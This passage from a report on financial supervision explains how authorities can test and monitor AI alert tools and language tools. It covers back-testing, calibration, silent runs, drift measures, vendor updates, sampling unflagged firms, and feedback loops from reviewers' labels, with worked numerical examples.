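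Machado takes a different view from the Cambridge study. In Starling Insights' *Balancing Innovation with Caution in Supervision* (2025), he argues that human judgement must remain central to supervision and that AI offers more than efficiency. Keeping human judgement central is easier for the ECB than for an authority with a handful of supervisors, which might leave most firms unexamined without autonomous tools. Such authorities have the most to gain from these tools but may also be the least able to notice when one goes wrong. At the launch of the Cambridge study, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to make AI part of their work.

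## How the tools are tested and monitored

Reviewers can correct only the alerts they see, so an authority also has to test the tool, before staff start using it and for as long as they rely on it. Most tests examine the alerts. Problems at firms the tool did not flag are much harder to find, and an authority has to look for them deliberately.

### Testing on later periods

A back-test applies a tool to past data to see how well it would have worked. Developers should train the tool on earlier years and test it on later ones, because the authority will use it on data from after the training period. A test on the same years as the training data can't detect drift, or a change in the base rate like the one that more than halved the precision of the European Banking Authority's distress model.

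A realistic back-test gives the tool only the information that supervisors had at the time. For example, developers may want to know how a model that predicts distress a year ahead would have performed if the authority had trained it at the end of 2020. They have to leave out the labels for mid-2020, because nobody yet knew which banks would be in distress by mid-2021. They also need the figures as banks first reported them, because a test on corrected figures would miss the false alerts that reporting errors would have caused. They can then move the training date forward a year and repeat the test. Separate results for each year are more informative than an average, which could hide a failure in a crisis year.

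Language models are also difficult to test on past cases because their training text may include what happened next. A model trained on news from 2023 could draw on reports of Credit Suisse's rescue when it assesses a prospectus from 2020. Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed the names from documents, which helps, but a model may still recognise a distinctive text.

Developers can also overestimate a tool's accuracy if they try many versions of it. If they test 20 versions on the same period and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a 2025 report from the Bank for International Settlements, lists a related risk called overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it can't predict accurately from other data. Setting aside one period and testing only the final version on it gives a fairer result. But no back-test can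 include a type of problem that has never occurred.

### Ranking and calibration

If staff can't review every alert, the precision of the highest-ranked ones matters most. In the 2,000-firm example, a single reviewer has time for 66 of the 115 alerts each quarter. About 14 of the top 66 are correct, a precision of 21%, compared with 14% for all 115. Another tool could have the same overall precision and recall but place only nine correct alerts in the top 66, which would make it a worse choice for this authority.

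This measure leaves out everything below the cut-off, and the authority has to recalculate it if the number of reviewers changes. It is also uncertain with so few cases, since 14 out of 66 is compatible with a long-run precision of between about 13% and 33%.

A calibration test also has to allow for chance. If 300 firms have scores that average 7.5%, about 22 of them should turn out to have the problem. Chance alone could easily produce between 14 and 31, so 25 would be unremarkable, but 45 would show that the scores are too low.

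The same test works for tools that predict a range. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists a tool, in use since September 2024, that predicts several percentiles for each figure a firm reports. An analyst compares the reported figure with these percentiles. About 5% of correct figures should lie above the predicted 95th percentile. If 10% do, twice as many correct figures look suspiciously high as the tool's developers intended.

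A well-calibrated tool is not necessarily useful. A tool that gave every firm in the example a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them have a serious problem, but supervisors could not use it to decide which firms to examine.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool processes live data while supervisors work without seeing its output. The authority then compares the alerts with what supervisors found on their own. This can reveal faults that a back-test on tidy historical files would miss, such as treating a late report as a fall to zero. It also shows which alerts are uninformative because supervisors already knew about the problem.

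A silent run is easiest when the tool supports an established process, because the authority can compare the model's alerts with its past findings. Boeddu and colleagues describe one authority that developed a machine-learning model to find outliers in a monitoring process that had existed for several years. They also report that two South African authorities move tools into full production only after the tools have proved effective and sustainable.

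Comparing the tool's findings with the supervisors' can also provide an estimate of how many problems both missed. If the tool finds 16 problems, supervisors independently find 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the tool has found 80% of the problems that supervisors found. If it found the same share of all problems, there would be 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 in total. The two lists together contain 18, so about two would remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if supervisors and the tool both tend to find the obvious cases, which is likely when they use the same reports.

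Silent running can't show how reviewers will react once they see the alerts. It also means that if the tool flags a bank that really is about to fail, the bank's supervisors won't see the alert. An authority could let one senior official who doesn't supervise the banks in the trial see the most serious alerts and pass them on. It should record each alert passed on and leave the bank concerned out of the comparison.

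### Test sets for language tools

To test a tool that reads or writes text, an authority needs a set of documents and questions with answers that experts have agreed on. Two experts should answer each question independently and then discuss their differences. If they initially disagree on 10% of the questions, a tool that matches the agreed answers 92% of the time may be about as good as a single expert.

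The set should include questions that the documents do not answer, to catch tools that always produce an answer. It should also include summaries with a known omission. The authority should withhold some of the material from developers and vendors, since a tool trained on the test answers will score well without being any better on new documents. A small set still gives only a rough result. A tool that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly could have a true accuracy of between about 89% and 98%.

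The BIS warns that generative tools may respond inconsistently to similar inputs. Testers should therefore ask each question several times and count how often the answer changes. A tool that answers correctly four times out of five may look reliable in a single test, but it will give some supervisors the wrong answer.

Published accounts of language tools often report other kinds of evidence. Dohotaru and colleagues describe how De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, developed an internal chatbot called ChatDNB. The team began with five public annual reports and then gave a pilot version more than 10,000 pages of laws, regulations and other supervisory material. Supervisors and policymakers reacted positively, which is good evidence that they wanted such a tool but does little to show that its answers were correct.

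In an Australian trial, three authorities worked with Amazon Web Services on a prototype that compared, queried and summarised documents. Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Amazon Web Services (2025) report up to "93 percent confidence" in some of its outputs. This figure does not show how many answers agreed with an expert's, though readers could easily mistake it for a measure of accuracy. It also describes the best outputs and comes partly from the vendor.

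Authorities could share the work of testing. *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) describes an event in June 2024 at which more than 50 people from 15 institutions worked on four uses of generative AI in supervision. The organisers shared the code with all members of the group, which has grown to 19 institutions, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. A common set of public documents with agreed answers would let members compare their versions. Each authority would still need questions about its own rules, in its own language.

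Some authorities also plan to use AI to check AI output. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) says that experts will evaluate AI uses beforehand and that "supervisor and evaluator agents" will help detect inaccurate or invented content. These agents also need testing. Testers can add known errors to some answers, then count how many errors the agents find and how many correct answers they reject.

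### Monitoring during use

The simplest thing to track is the share of alerts that reviewers reject. Reviewers who judged all 115 alerts correctly would reject 99 of them, or 86%. If the rate fell to 60%, the tool might have improved, problems might have become more common, or reviewers might have started to accept alerts without checking them. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A change of up to about nine percentage points between two quarters could also be due to chance.

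The authority can test reviewers by adding alerts it knows to be false to their queue and counting how many they reject. If a reviewer rejects 17 out of 20, their true rejection rate is probably between 64% and 95%, so comparing individual reviewers takes many planted alerts. Someone must also remove the planted alerts before they lead to a letter or an inspection.

Testers can also plant problems in the tool's data. They might copy a real bank report, delete a zero from one figure, and check whether the tool raises an alert. Dohotaru and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a tool fail. To test a tool that reads documents, they could rewrite a risky clause in unusual language or move it to an appendix. These tests measure performance only on problems the testers thought of, and real wrongdoers may be more inventive.

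To detect drift, an authority can compare new data with the training data. One common measure is the population stability index. It divides the values into bands and adds up the following for each band:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 10% of banks in the training data had low liquidity, 80% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 20%, 70% and 10%. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.875) + 0, or about 0.08, where ln is the natural logarithm. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as a minor change, even though the share of banks with low liquidity has doubled. An authority should therefore check the bands that matter most as well as the total.

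Data can change without making a tool less accurate, for example if banks all hold more cash. A change in accounting rules might leave the figures looking much the same but alter their meaning, which can make the tool less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires comparing predictions with confirmed outcomes, which take a year to arrive when a model predicts distress a year ahead. Data checks are useful mainly because they can give a warning sooner.

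Bains and colleagues recommend procedures for continuous monitoring and retraining. An authority should test a retrained model before replacing the old one, because recent data may contain errors or reflect an unusual period.

### Re-testing after an update

A vendor's update can change a tool's output even if the authority's data and instructions stay the same. The authority should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every result that changed. For example, if the old version answered 180 of 200 test questions correctly and the new one 184, the new version could have corrected 14 old mistakes and made 10 new ones. Reviewers who had learned where the old version was unreliable would have no reason to expect the new mistakes.

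The authority can make this comparison only if it knows about the update and can still run the old version. A contract should therefore require notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available. Bains and colleagues advise authorities that use outside providers to arrange continuing monitoring, independent assurance and exit plans. Boeddu and colleagues warn that an authority can become dependent on a vendor if it adopts an opaque system that its staff can't adapt. They recommend securing access to source code and documentation.

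Some tools can also change without a formal update. The BIS notes that developers can program algorithms to incorporate new data and modify themselves, sometimes with unintended results. Keeping an alert tool unchanged between tests is safer because staff can then trace each alert to a version with known error rates.

An authority also needs a plan in case a tool fails. The US Treasury's procedure for AI systems that do not comply with its rules is to suspend access, stop the system, secure the data and begin correcting the problem. A supervisor that depends on a tool to choose which firms to inspect would also need a replacement method, perhaps the tool's previous version or a simple ranking of firms by size and capital.

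### Looking for missed cases

None of this monitoring can measure recall, the share of actual problems that the tool flags, if supervisors investigate only alerts. The authority would find the same 16 problems among its 115 alerts whether the tool had missed 4 others or 40.

The direct remedy is to examine a random sample of firms without an alert. In the 2,000-firm example, 4 missed cases lie among 1,885 unflagged firms. If the authority samples 200, each missed case has about a 10.6% chance of being in the sample and an 89.4% chance of staying out. The probability that all four stay out is

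0.894 × 0.894 × 0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 64%

So the authority would probably find nothing, even though the tool had missed a fifth of all serious problems.

A sample without problems is also compatible with a much worse tool. To find the highest plausible rate of missed cases, the authority can ask which rate would produce an empty sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − rate)^200 = 5%

If about 1.5% of the 1,885 firms were missed cases, there would be around 28 of them, and the tool's recall would be 36% (16 out of 44) instead of 80%.

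Larger samples take a lot of staff time. At six hours per firm, reviewing 200 firms takes 1,200 hours, about three quarters of one person's working year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four missed cases, the authority would have to review nearly 1,000 firms. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every problem. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing all four cases in a sample of 200 rises from 64% to about 80%.

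The authority can improve its chance of finding missed cases by sampling more heavily among firms just below the alert threshold. Suppose that the 385 unflagged firms with the highest scores contain three of the missed cases and the other 1,500 contain one. A sample of 150 from the first group and 50 from the second has a 78% chance of finding at least one, compared with 36% for a simple random sample of the same size. When estimating the total number of missed cases, the authority has to weight each case it finds by the number of firms it represents, which is about 2.6 in the first group and 30 in the second.

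This method works well if the tool almost detected the problems it missed. A new type of fraud may receive a very low score, so the authority should never stop sampling the firms that look safest. The authority can also combine random samples from several years. If the tool missed four cases every year, five annual samples of 200 would together have an 89% chance of including at least one missed case. But combining years hides any change in the tool's recall during that time.

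### When reviewers' decisions become labels

Many authorities will want to retrain a tool on reviewers' decisions about its alerts. This gives them new labels with little extra work, but it can also train the tool to repeat the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts about small cooperative banks, the next version will give similar banks lower scores. The tool will then flag those banks less often, so reviewers will have fewer chances to discover the mistake. If the authority also labels every unflagged firm as sound, the tool will be trained to treat firms whose problems it missed as healthy.

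When reviewers defer to the tool, it seems more precise than it is. The reviewer in the earlier example who relied on the same faulty database as the tool accepted about 14 correct alerts and 46 false ones. If the authority treats these decisions as correct, it will calculate a precision of 60 out of 115, or 52%, when the real figure is 14%. Retraining the tool on these decisions will train it to flag cases where the database is wrong, and testing the new version against the same decisions will make it seem better.

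Such a loop could begin with one of the Federal Reserve's pilot tools, which it describes as a random forest that looks for banks engaged in novel activities. The model learns which items in banks' regular reports are associated with being on internal supervisory lists, then classifies other banks by their similarity to those on the lists. If staff added banks to the lists because the model had flagged them, and later retrained it on the longer lists, the model would be learning partly from its own classifications. To prevent this, staff could record why each bank was added and leave out of the training data those added only because of the model.

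A blind second reading can measure how much reviewers defer to a tool. The second reader receives the firm's file without the score, the alert or the first reader's verdict. The sample should include accepted alerts, rejected alerts and unflagged firms, or the reader will know that every file was flagged as suspicious. If second readers reject half of the alerts that first readers accepted, the authority should not use the accepted ones as labels without further checks. Both readers can still make the same mistake if the file contains errors.

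Random inspections avoid more of these problems because inspectors collect new evidence and the tool doesn't influence which firms they visit. But they are expensive, so an authority may obtain only a few labels from them each year. It can use these labels mainly for testing and train the tool on cheaper ones, provided it records where each label came from.

| Source of the label | Use in training | Use in testing |
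|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Yes, if there are enough | Best available evidence |
| Blind second reading | Yes | Yes, for problems visible in the file |
| Reviewer who saw the alert | With caution | Not as the only evidence |
| Firm's own reply | With caution | Only with supporting documents |
| Nobody checked | Not as a sound firm | No |

Keeping labels from reviewers' decisions separate from labels from random inspections lets developers test a model against each. If a model trained on reviewers' decisions predicts those decisions well but does badly on random inspections, it has probably learned the reviewers' habits rather than how to detect the underlying problem.

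### What explanations tell a reviewer

Many tools use feature attribution to show which inputs contributed most to a score. One popular method calculates Shapley values by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score.

For example, the savings bank with a 30% score might have two unusual features, a fall in liquid assets and rapid loan growth. If the average bank scores 2%, the fall in liquid assets alone might raise the score to 20%, and loan growth alone to 6%. The fall in liquid assets then adds 18 points if it is counted first and 24 if it is counted second, an average of 21. Loan growth adds 4 points if counted first and 10 if counted second, an average of 7. The two averages add up to 28 points, the difference between this bank's score and the average bank's.

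The analyst now knows to check the liquidity figure first. If it is wrong, the analyst can correct it and run the tool again to see whether the alert disappears. Attribution can also expose a badly designed tool. If the date a bank filed its report contributes most to many alerts, the tool may have learned something about past filing deadlines that is unrelated to risk.

But attribution explains a score that can itself be wrong. A false liquidity figure would receive the same 21 points as a correct one. A large contribution also doesn't show that the input caused the bank's difficulties, or that changing it would solve them. If a tool uses three similar measures of liquidity, the method may divide the points among them, so that none looks important. An attribution can't reflect information the tool never received, such as a letter from the bank.

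A language model generates its written explanation as text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. Reviewers should check each claim against the source document and use the explanation as a guide to where to look. Explanations can also make reviewers more willing to accept a wrong answer, so an authority should test whether staff catch more errors with explanations than without.

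Dohotaru and colleagues recommend explainable models but point out that too much transparency could show banks how to change their data to avoid an alert. An authority can reduce this risk by giving its own reviewers the full explanation but telling banks only the facts and reasons behind a decision, not the tool's exact thresholds.

### What authorities require of themselves

The clearest example of binding rules comes from the Federal Reserve, whose Board is a US federal agency and so must follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or access to credit. Agencies have to test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and have them reviewed by someone who did not help develop them.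 Without a waiver, an agency must stop using any system that does not comply.

These duties may have little effect on alert tools. In 2025, the Federal Reserve reported no uses that affect rights or safety, so it left the risk-management part of its inventory blank. It classified its tools for finding anomalies in firms' reports as "not high-impact". This is understandable, because an analyst looks at the output and the usual consequence is a question about data. But the analyst doesn't see problems the tool misses, so human review is a poor reason to test it less.

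The Board may test these tools thoroughly. The Federal Reserve says it has processes for validating models, reviewing code and assessing security when an AI use moves from pilot to production. But it publishes its detailed AI policy only on an internal site, and the inventory has a column for the data used to evaluate each model but none for the results, so outsiders can't tell how often the tools are wrong.

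The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, dated 30 October 2026, is still based on the same OMB memorandum. The Federal Reserve changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in its documents after an executive order in September 2026. The new name doesn't mean the tools have become more capable.

International organisations offer advice that authorities are free to ignore:

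| Source | Main recommendations on testing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Testing, monitoring and independent review of high-impact AI | Binding on US federal agencies |
| Federal Reserve's AI policy | Approval and risk management for the Board's own AI | Binding on its staff |
| Bains and colleagues (IMF) | Approval before deployment, performance monitoring, records of each model's life | Advice |
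| Dohotaru and colleagues (World Bank) | Regular accuracy audits, adversarial tests, a start with low-risk uses | Advice |
| BIS | Risk classification, tests of controls, monitoring in operation | Advice |

The BIS report, from a group of central banks in the Americas that includes Brazil's, recommends the "three lines of defence" that many banks use. For an alert tool, the supervisors who use it would form the first line, a separate risk team the second and internal auditors the third. This separation is valuable because developers have an interest in a good result. A small authority may have only one person who understands the model, but it could ask another authority to repeat the test.

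Bains and colleagues suggest matching oversight to a tool's impact, with a board committee overseeing the most important uses. They also cite the guidance on model risk that the ECB, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have issued for banks. An authority could reasonably hold its own tools to the standards it expects of the firms it supervises. It cannot learn a tool's error rate from risk assessments like the ECB's, or internal guidelines like those at the Central Bank of Brazil, alone.

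Testing also requires skills that many authorities lack. In the survey by Boeddu and colleagues, 14 of 27 authorities named model-related difficulties, including validation and testing, among their five main barriers to using AI. An authority with few specialists might start by recording every verdict, keeping a fixed test set and sampling a few unflagged firms each quarter.

Staff at the Central Bank of Brazil and the European Banking Authority have shown that authorities can publish error rates. An authority could publish the number of alerts it checked, how many were correct, and what it found in its sample of unflagged firms, while keeping the thresholds and the firms' names confidential.
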